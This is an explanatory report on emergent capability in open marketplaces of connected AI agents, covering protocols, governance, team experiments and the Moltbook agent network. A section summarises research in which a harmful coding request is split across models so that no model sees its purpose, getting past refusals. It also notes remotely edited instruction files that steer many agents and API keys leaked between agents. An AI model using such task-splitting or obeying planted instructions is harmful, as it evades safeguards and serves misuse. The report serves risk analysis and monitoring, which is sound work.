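# Monitoring for emergent capability in open marketplaces of interoperating AI agents

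## What is an open marketplace of AI agents, and how do agents in it connect?

An open marketplace of AI agents is a setting where agents built by different companies and individuals can find one another, hand over work and pay for it, with no single organisation in charge. An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Most agents still work alone, with tools chosen by their builder or user. Since late 2024, though, a few shared technical standards have made it much easier to connect one company's agent to another company's tools or agents, because nobody has to write new code for each pairing.

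Composition means connecting separately built agents and tools so that one can use another's output. A group connected this way may have an emergent capability, meaning that it can do a task no member can do alone. Monitoring for such a capability is hard because each company usually sees little beyond its own agent and the parties it deals with directly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, lists among its concerns populations of agents that "acquire collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses and no Principal sanctioned". A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

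### What an agent is made of

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, which produces only output such as text, including text that names a next step. The harness is the software that turns this text into an action, such as editing a file, and feeds the outcome back to the model. It can also hold an action until a human approves it. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and outside services. A program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer has no loop of planning, acting and observing, so it is not an agent. This report uses verbs such as "plan" and "negotiate" as shorthand for patterns in the software's output, without implying understanding or intent.

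An agent's tools determine how it can affect the world. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. A model with a money-transfer tool can do things that the same model with only a calendar reader cannot. Other agents can also extend an agent's abilities. An agent that cannot run code can still get code run if it can send the code to an agent that does.

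### One request, from discovery to payment

Suppose a buyer at a furniture company asks an agent, A, to find which of forty sawmills has the lowest delivered price for oak and to order a trial batch. A can do little more than plan, delegate and look things up in the company's own systems, so it needs B, which searches the web; C, which extracts data from documents; and D, which writes and runs code. Each of the four agents has a different builder and a different operator (whoever runs the agent).

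A first has to find other agents, usually through a registry, a directory in which operators list agents or tools. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that web-service engineers were already using a "publish-find-bind" model in the early 2000s, in which a provider publishes a description, another party finds it, and that party's software connects. For agents, the description is an Agent Card, a small file that an operator puts at a fixed location on its own web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, how to reach it and what credentials it requires. There is no master list of these cards. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains that A's operator can use a public or internal catalogue, or enter the cards' locations by hand. Beheshti and colleagues complain that agents' abilities reach the market as informal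 descriptions in ordinary language that are unverified and non-binding.

Tools also have directories, and the official one for the Model Context Protocol, the most common tool standard, describes publicly available tool servers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* names Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among the directory's backers and still labels it a preview. Anyone can report a published listing for spam, malicious code or impersonation, and the maintainers can then remove it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) notes that the maintainers have left source code scanning and defences against tools with hidden hostile instructions to a later version. The official registry is also far from complete. In February 2026 it was about a tenth the size of Smithery, a rival directory that Stein drew on.

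Before delegating anything, A uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main tool protocol, to check how much oak the workshop consumes. A protocol is a standard set of rules for formatting and exchanging data between systems. An MCP server is a lightweight program that offers one or more tools to any agent that follows the rules, and a call to it is a short structured request. The sample request in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes contains little more than an instruction to call a tool, the tool's name ("search"), the search term ("otters"), and the name and version of the calling software. Since the July 2026 version of the standard, any copy of a server can answer a request without a record of earlier ones. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that now looks after several such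 projects.

Agents delegate tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), the main agent-to-agent protocol. A sends C a message with the sawmills' price lists and asks for a table of prices and delivery terms. C's server opens a task with its own identifier, which moves through a fixed set of states: submitted, working, and finally completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The task can also pause for more input, for example if a price list is illegible. C returns the finished table as what the standard calls an artifact. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, stresses that the protocol is designed to keep the agent at the other end opaque. A's operator gets a card, a task number and a series of states, but not C's tools, memory, model or plan. If C delegates half of the price lists to a fifth agent, A2A does not require C's operator to disclose this.

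Google published A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing protocol merged into it in August 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Axios (2026), in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, says A2A saves businesses from having to custom-build every connection between agents from different providers.

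A tool reached through MCP has a described input and output, while a remote agent reached through A2A can ask questions, suggest a substitute and decide for itself how to do the work. Jones and Blount add that this distinction depends on the interaction, not the code behind it, and that one system may offer both kinds of connection. An agent can therefore look like a plain tool from outside, so any count of agents in a marketplace is approximate.

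B has found the price lists, C has extracted the figures, and D has written and run a program that ranks the offers. Only the order still has to be placed. In a similar example, where a restaurant buys ingredients, Jones and Blount use the Universal Commerce Protocol to structure the checkout and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to carry proof that somebody authorised the purchase. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, explains that AP2 records the buyer's authority in two digitally signed "mandates", one for what to buy and one for how to pay. The mandates start out "open" and set only limits, such as oak of a certain grade, a maximum of £2,000 and payment by the company card. They become "closed" once there is a particular basket at a particular price, and the buyer need not be present when that happens. Nawrocki (2026)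 reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that Google gave AP2 to the Alliance at the end of April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, the working group that develops it further has chairs from Mastercard and Visa.

Few people write these rules. MCP has two lead maintainers, who hold their posts for life and have the final say, and six core maintainers under them. The foundation above them had 247 member organisations in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), but members have unequal influence. According to Bucknall and colleagues' reading of the charter, each of the eight "platinum" members (AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) has a board seat, that tier is capped at eight, and all the "gold" members share a single seat. Silver and associate members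 have none. However, the maintainers control only the text of the standard. Anyone may deviate from it in their own software, and writing the standard doesn't give anyone the ability to shut down a running agent.

### Three settings

How much anyone can do about a connected group of agents depends on the governance its members have in common. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

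Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their permissions and can reach all of them. The furniture company would have singular governance if it ran A, B, C and D itself.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules that they negotiated or a platform set. Each organisation runs its own agents and has no direct control over the others'. If the four operators had all joined one platform, the platform could expel C for breaking its terms but might not be able to inspect C.

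An open environment has no central authority. Agents meet over public infrastructure, any common standards are voluntary, and it is sensible to distrust a stranger's agent at first. If A found D only through a card on a website, they are in an open environment.

A single job can span these settings. If A and B belong to the same platform and D belongs to none, the platform's rules bind A and B but not D. A marketplace is any venue where agents or tools from separate builders are on offer and where agents can transact, and many such venues have terms that members must accept. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the phrase "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets of this kind. It also introduces the term "permeability" for the extent to which events inside such a market affect the outside and the reverse, and argues that a completely sealed market would have no value. For monitoring purposes,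 a marketplace is open to the degree that its agents can deal with others whom its rules do not bind.

### The parties

Six kinds of party have some hand in what a connected group does.

| Party | What it does | In the oak purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Possibly one company behind all four agents |
| Agent builder | Adds the harness, scaffold and instructions | A different firm for each agent |
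| Operator | Runs an agent or a tool server and can switch it off | A different firm for each agent, plus those that run the tool servers |
| Marketplace or registry operator | Lists agents or tools and can delist them | The catalogues in which A looked |
| Protocol maintainer | Writes the standard | The MCP and A2A projects, and the FIDO Alliance for AP2 |
| Principal | Gives the agent its task and authority | The furniture company |

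One company can hold several of these roles. Google trains models, created A2A and AP2, hosts other firms' agents in its cloud and has a seat on the foundation's board. Builder and operator can also be hard to tell apart. Reid and colleagues describe a growing trade in ready-made agents, which lets a company run agents without the expertise to build one. They note that the supplier's engineers sometimes work inside the customer's systems. Delegation makes the last row of the table harder to fill in, because C works at A's request, under instructions that C's operator wrote, for the eventual benefit of the furniture company.

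### How much of this exists at the end of 2026

The standards for connecting agents are widely used, but deliberate connections between different organisations' agents are much less common. Reid and colleagues describe multi-agent coordination by design as "rare" in their snapshot of mid-2026, for which they consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. This is a judgement based on a few consultations, not a survey. Companies have many agents but mostly keep them separate. Some agents help staff write code or do research, where a person or a test can check the output. Others deal with customers and do narrow jobs, such as processing forms, under tight restrictions. The exceptions are modest: coding agents that start helper agents, agents that encounter each other in a shared calendar or codebase, and routing agents that pass a query to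 a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) gives a rosier picture. It reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that the protocol is in production use in supply chains, financial services and phones. Huawei, for instance, has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside apps. The messaging app WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can start messages or calls through them. The foundation has an interest in promoting A2A, and the number of backers measures support rather than traffic. The Huawei case does link agents from different companies at large scale, but Huawei runs the platform, so the case is closer to the federated setting than to the open one.

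Consumer agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes are also entering the open setting. They pursue broad requests with little supervision, and their users can run them without a risk department's permission. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenClaw type as a persistent workspace of files, terminal and browser combined with "skills", which are reusable procedures for getting a task done. People publish skills in online registries, so a consumer's agent can use procedures written by strangers. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. When such a service is itself an agent, the two agents interact even though neither side planned to connect them.

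The best figures are for tools. Stein collected public MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, then used a language model to remove entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 of 73,338 candidates. These servers offered 177,436 tools in February 2026, up from about 4,900 in January 2025.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
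| New servers with signs of AI help in their making | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Action tools as a share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers with tools that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Server downloads per month | 0.08 million (January 2025) | 14 million |

For the first row, Stein counted a project as AI-assisted if its public history from its first month credited an AI coding assistant as co-author or contained a configuration file for one, a bot account, or a comment mentioning one. This method misses programmers who used an assistant and left no sign of it, so the true share is probably higher. But a configuration file does not show that AI wrote most of the code. Even so, human programming time is ceasing to limit how many new tools, and so how many new combinations of tools, appear each month.

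Download counts are a weaker guide. They measure installations rather than calls, were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and omit servers used remotely without installation. About 90% of downloads were for software development and other IT work, so the typical user in these data is a programmer trying something out. The payment figure likewise counts the servers that could move money and doesn't measure how much they moved.

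In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software development kits, the ready-made code programmers use to build both servers and the software that calls them. This number isn't comparable with Stein's figures for servers, because it measures downloads of the kits, and automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly. It does show that growth continued well past February. None of these counts measures how often agents of different operators call one another, which bears most directly on emergent capability.

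## Can connected agents do what none of them can do alone?

Sometimes they can, and it is possible to say fairly exactly what that means. Take a group of agents and list every task that at least one member can do alone. Then list every task that the connected group can do. The group's emergent capability consists of the tasks on the second list that are missing from the first. In symbols, if T(i) is the set of tasks that member i can do and T(G) is the set that the group can do, then

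emergent capability = T(G) − [T(1) ∪ T(2) ∪ … ∪ T(n)]

where ∪ merges the members' lists and the minus sign removes everything on the merged list.

"Can do" also needs a definition. Few agents always succeed or always fail at a task, so somebody has to choose a minimum success rate and a limit on time and money. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask for tasks that a network can "routinely" solve and no agent can solve alone (*Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025). A group that succeeds once by luck would not meet this standard.

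Emergent capability, by this definition, also depends on what each member can do alone. If a very able agent joins a group, the group's emergent capability can shrink to nothing even though the group has lost no abilities, because the newcomer alone can do everything the group can. Emergent capability measures how much you would underestimate a group if you tested its members one at a time and assumed the group could do no more, so a small value doesn't show that the group is harmless.

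### Where the extra capability comes from

The obvious way for connected agents to do more together is to combine complementary skills. In the oak purchase, B can search the web but can't write the program that ranks the sawmills' offers, and D can write the program but has no prices to put in it.

An agent needs access as well as skill. A sawmill may show its trade prices only to agents with a customer login, so an agent without one can't read them however good its model is. Similarly, only the furniture company's own agent can use the company card. A group of agents can pool data, credentials and money without any member becoming more skilful.

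The third source is splitting a task so that no agent sees its purpose. Suppose a buyer wants a protected timber that is illegal to import. An agent asked to arrange the whole purchase may refuse, but three agents might help if one is asked only to list the timber's trade names, another to collect freight quotes and the third to fill in a form. Here "can do" has to include "will do", because one of the agents may have had all the necessary skills from the start and been held back only by its training to refuse.

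In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this kind of splitting on models from different developers. They paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that refuses less but often lacks the skill. The strong model did a difficult, harmless part and the weak model did the rest. On 300 requests for a working program with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task did not help when a single model did both parts, so the gain came from combining the models.

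Other pairs gained much less. Mixtral, another weak model, went from 25% alone to 31% with Claude 3 Opus, and Llama 2 13B reached only 4%. Another language model graded the results, so the exact percentages are a little doubtful, and all of these models are now long out of date. But the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for a few grading errors to explain. The strong model also produced nothing harmful, so its operator would have seen ordinary programming requests in the logs. Jones and colleagues' models were built independently, but a person fixed the procedure in advance, so the models did not find each other or agree on who would do what.

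### The arithmetic of four agents

Suppose the furniture company could give the oak purchase to a single generalist agent in place of A, B, C and D. The job has four steps: plan, search, extract the prices, and write and run the code. The generalist succeeds at each of the first three steps with a chance of 0.9, but at the coding step with a chance of only 0.1. If every step has to work and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of finishing is

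0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.073, or about 7%.

Four specialists, each with a chance of 0.9 at its own step, finish with a chance of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%.

The specialists are no better than the generalist at three of the four steps. They do better overall because the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the success rates at each step, and the generalist's rate was very low at the remaining one.

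Whether this is an emergent capability depends on the success rate required. If "can do" means succeeding at least half the time, the group can do the job but neither the generalist nor any specialist can. If the bar is 5%, the generalist can do it too, and a group that includes it gains only reliability. The answer also depends on how many tries are allowed. With fifteen independent tries, the generalist would succeed at least once 68% of the time. Where a computer can check the answer and a failed try does no harm, as with a mathematical proof, the team's only advantage may be lower cost. When the job is ordering oak, however, repeated failures could leave the company with a lot of the wrong wood.

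The same multiplication also works against teams. Ten steps with a 0.9 chance each will all succeed only 35% of the time, and connecting agents tends to add steps because each handover can fail. If each of the three handovers in the oak purchase preserves everything the next agent needs 95% of the time, the team's chance of success drops from 66% to 56%. A generalist would match that if its chance at the coding step rose from 0.1 to about 0.77, which is still below D's.

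Checking can prevent many of these failures. If a reliable check catches each failed step and allows one more independent try, each step's success rate rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and ten steps succeed about 90% of the time. But a second try by a copy of the same model may not be independent, because copies in similar circumstances tend to make the same bad decision, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). An agent from another builder might be a better checker, which would in principle give an open marketplace an advantage over one company's team of copies.

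### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues extend this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall well short of AGI and pass tasks to whichever member has the right skill or tool. In their example, four agents with the same roles as in the oak purchase produce a financial report. Most safety methods instead assume that AGI would be a single model, which its developer could test and correct before release.

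The argument starts from the uneven abilities of current AI. A model may reason at PhD level on one problem and make a basic mistake on an easier one. Builders also make agents more specialised when they add a scaffold, since instructions and tools that suit legal work may get in the way of chemistry. Together, the agents in a market have a wider range of skills than any one of them.

Cost also matters, because most tasks don't need a frontier model (one of the most capable available), and businesses often settle for something cheaper that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand for cheaper models to support large numbers of narrow agents. They suggest that a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper even if frontier model prices fell a lot.

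Skills spread across a market are useless to a buyer whose agent can't find or call them. This is why Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of standards such as MCP and A2A may matter as much as improvement in the agents themselves. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network stays sparse and any general capability comes later. If connecting them comes to take almost no effort, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it. The network looks sparse at the moment, since Reid and colleagues found that agents rarely coordinated deliberately in mid-2026.

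The most worrying part of the hypothesis is that a patchwork could improve suddenly. It could improve gradually as agents gain skills, but it could also jump when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, an agent or program that splits up tasks and chooses who does each part. In the oak purchase, A must choose the right agent for three of the four steps. If it chooses correctly half the time, the team finishes 8% of its jobs. With a new orchestrator that chooses correctly 95% of the time, the team finishes 56%. B, C and D have not changed, so retesting them individually would not reveal the improvement.

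Tomašev and colleagues don't think a central orchestrator is strictly necessary, because agents could find and buy one another's skills directly. They would still count a network that included people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work. There might be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives, and they recommend watching what the most capable groups can do over time.

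This argument is about a possible future. It shows how general capability could come from a network, but a group can have plenty of emergent capability while covering only a small part of "any task humans can routinely perform." The case for monitoring requires only the weaker claim that a connected group can gain some abilities its members lack, because one of those abilities may be dangerous long before the group is generally capable.

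### Would a stronger single model make the patchwork unnecessary?

The natural objection is that the gaps between agents' skills are closing, and if one model is good at everything, A has little reason to call B, C or D. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices.

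*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence for the objection. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. In an "independent" team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. A "centralised" team has an orchestrator, a "decentralised" team lets all its members talk to each other, and a "hybrid" team combines the two. Every arrangement had the same tools and a comparable computing budget, so a team could not beat a single agent just by using far more computing.

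| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse. Kim and colleagues attribute the spread to how well each task divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each move depended on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and made it. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory,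 which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the benefit of more agents varies with 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. This reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of roughly 45%. But the 0.040 coefficient is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true turning point could be well above or below 45%. The whole model explains a little over a third of the variation in results, and there are exceptions to the pattern. Some teams did better on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and most did worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34% of the time. The general tendency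 is believable, and it fits earlier work they cite, in which teams help less as models improve. I think the 45% figure is too uncertain to base a rule on or to show that a marketplace is safe.

On those command-line tasks, the results ranged from a marginal gain for independent teams to a 19% loss for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures at 17.2 times the single-agent level for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones, where the orchestrator could catch an error before passing it on. But once they allowed for the other factors, this measure did not predict which teams succeeded.

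The experiment leaves out most of what the patchwork hypothesis relies on. Each team consisted of copies of one model with the same tools, so no member had a skill or a login that the others lacked. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing up work helps, but not what happens when one agent needs something that only another has.

The objection fails on access, because a better model doesn't come with the sawmill's trade prices or the authority to spend the furniture company's money. The objection may also fail on hidden purposes. In Jones and colleagues' tests, four of the five weak models did best when paired with the strongest of the refusing models, so a better strong partner usually made the combination more capable.

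It is less clear whether specialists save money. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). If extracting one price list takes 10,000 tokens, forty lists cost $16. A specialist at a tenth of the price would save the furniture company about $14, which is hardly worth the trouble of finding one. A wholesaler with a million such documents would save $360,000. But agents in a team also spend tokens communicating with each other. Kim and colleagues put the overhead of a centralised team at 285%, which means it uses almost four times as many tokens as a single agent. At that rate, specialists would have to charge less than about a quarter of the generalist's price for the team to be cheaper. The "slightly cheaper" specialists that Tomašev and colleagues describe would therefore cost more than the generalist on all but the simplest handovers.

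So a stronger single model weakens the case for combining skills, and may eliminate it for many everyday jobs. It affects the other two sources of emergent capability much less.

### What large teams of copies have achieved

A single agent also lacks time. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 copies of one model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but turning his 129-page proof into a form a computer could check step by step had long been a goal.

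Anthropic had already reached that goal in September 2026, using dozens of agents, a researcher directing them and a special platform called Prove2Me. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been working on his own computer-checked version, congratulates Anthropic on completing the last of a well-known list of 100 such challenges. The November team had no researcher directing it and did not have Prove2Me. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

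| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | About 6 billion tokens | About a third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |
| Direction | A researcher and Prove2Me | One lead agent and 19 automatic reminders |

The November agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the September proof. They also ran on a newer model, so the table doesn't show what the larger team contributed by itself.

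If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they put in a total of 28,700 hours, which would take one agent at the same pace more than three years. The proof is therefore a good candidate for an emergent capability of the team if the time limit is two days. With no time limit it may not be one, since a single agent might eventually find the proof too. The time limit matters in practice because anyone trying to stop a harmful project would have much less time to act if it took days instead of three years.

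The September project is also the nearest thing to a real case of the sudden jump that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped working together effectively. Martin reports that moving to Prove2Me solved the problem. The platform shared out the work better by keeping a map of which statements depended on which and letting any agent look up the pieces that were ready to work on.

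Other teams have had results on a similar scale. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The resulting 100,000-line compiler cost $20,000 and could build the core of the Linux operating system. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026), an investor's blog post, says that OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had an answer after 88 hours.

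Large numbers of agents don't guarantee any of this. Anthropic let teams of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a computer game. As the teams grew, a smaller share of their code changes made it into the finished product, and the drop was steep for two older models. Agents running on two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by rarely working on each other's files. All the games were bad. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains level off or reverse as more agents join.

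A security experiment shows how easy it is to overrate a team of agents. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for flaws and discuss their findings on a shared forum, where they built tools and began to specialise. They found 266 flaws, against 21 for agents working separately. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both methods covered, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the team was not simply doing the separate agents' job faster, and it missed nine of the flaws they found.

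All of these were teams under one operator, and mostly copies of one model. In the November proof, Anthropic could check every command before it ran, and all traffic passed through a gateway Anthropic controlled. The results show what agents can do when somebody has connected them, given them a common goal and paid for the whole team, none of which a marketplace provides automatically.

### When agents hold different facts or serve different people

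Agents from separate companies will usually know different things, and pooling that knowledge is hard even for copies of one model. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared pointed to the wrong option, but the private facts each agent held, taken together, pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

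*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to a marketplace by giving each agent a different user. The agents had no common goal and had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. In each of 77 scenarios, the study compared a team of these agents with a single agent that served all the users. The teams did worse in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the single agent. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%.

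In larger teams, most agents did nothing. As the number of users sharing the budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also sometimes failed even though one of their agents had the necessary information. In the clinic, when patients' details arrived over several calls, some Opus 5 agent had all the facts about a patient in 80% of the cases where the team failed to book that patient in time.

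Small changes to how the teams were organised made a large difference. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The instructions were to insist on a same-day booking, to act on what other callers had said and to book before ending the call. With the shared budget, Claude teams of four and eight beat the single agent when they were given a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, but the largest teams did not.

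These experiments still used copies of one model within each team, and the researchers ran both sides of every conversation. Jones and colleagues combined models from different developers, but a human-written script directed them. A direct test of the marketplace case would need agents with different builders, operators and principals, each holding skills or access that the others lack. It would compare the group with its best member on the same budget. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence on teams suggests that strangers' agents will often coordinate badly. It also suggests that poor coordination is fragile protection, because a lead agent or a few lines of instruction can fix it, and any operator in an open marketplace can supply either.

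## What have groups of agents been observed to do?

Large groups of agents have filled a social network with posts, settled on shared words in a laboratory game, traded in a simulated market and, in July 2026, broken into another company's systems. Only the events around the July attack give good evidence of an emergent capability. Some of the rest is emergent behaviour, a pattern in what a group does that nobody designed any member to produce, such as a convention or a wave of copying. A group can show emergent behaviour without gaining any new ability. Some of what looked emergent at first probably came from people typing or from software working through a checklist.

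### Moltbook and its instruction file

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post and people may only read. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and within 72 hours it had a claimed 1.5 million registered agents (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*). Posts about machine consciousness, a religion based on crustaceans and the end of humanity soon spread far beyond the site. Moltbook is relevant here because its agents, unlike those in any laboratory team, had thousands of owners and ran on a mixture of models.

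The agents returned to Moltbook because they were following instructions in a file. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that an owner installs Moltbook as a skill for OpenClaw, the consumer agent software. Under the skill's instructions, the agent adds the site to its "heartbeat", a timer that runs a list of recurring chores. Each time the timer fires, the agent downloads a file from Moltbook's server and follows the instructions in it, which are to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. The site offers no reward for this, though its instructions urge agents to "be the friend who shows up". Because each agent downloads a fresh copy every time, whoever edits the file can change what thousands of strangers' agents do within the hour.

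Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes.

| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-in every 30 minutes, previously every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on a new agent's first day | First-day actions fell from 33 to 4 per agent |
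| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle to verify that posters are AI, and looser rules on following | Posts rose 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with a warning against posting just because time has passed | Posts fell 48% |

These comparisons have no control group, and the site's traffic was fluctuating widely anyway. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83% after the ban, for example, but their share of the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because agents were posting less of everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that agents do what is on the checklist and ignore advice elsewhere in the files is too simple. The March checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote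 rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The February limits allowed a new agent three posts on its first day, yet new agents still averaged 3.57. Still, shifts as large as those of 8 February and 1 March are hard to explain without the files. The volume of posting on Moltbook was therefore mostly the result of a scheduled job, not a new capability or an emergent behaviour.

### 1.5 million agents, 17,000 people

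The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was publicly accessible. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. One person could register a million agents with a short program, and people could post directly under an agent's name. Most of the registered agents may never have done anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 121,000 accounts that posted in the 40 days to 9 March, 8% of the number registered in the first three days.

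The number of accounts in a marketplace is a poor measure of how many independent parties are present. If 500 agents all recommend the same sawmill, it matters a great deal whether they act for 500 principals or one.

Wiz also found 4,060 private conversations between agents in the database. Some contained passwords for outside services, including keys that let the holder use OpenAI's models at the owner's expense. Agents with different owners were sharing access in messages that the owners might never read. This could contribute to emergent capability, but Wiz does not report that any agent used a key it got this way.

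### Who was behind the famous posts?

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate people from software by timing. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while an agent that a person prompts should post erratically. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li classes an account below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this test, 55% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, to their earliest posts and found that none began with an account in the autonomous range.

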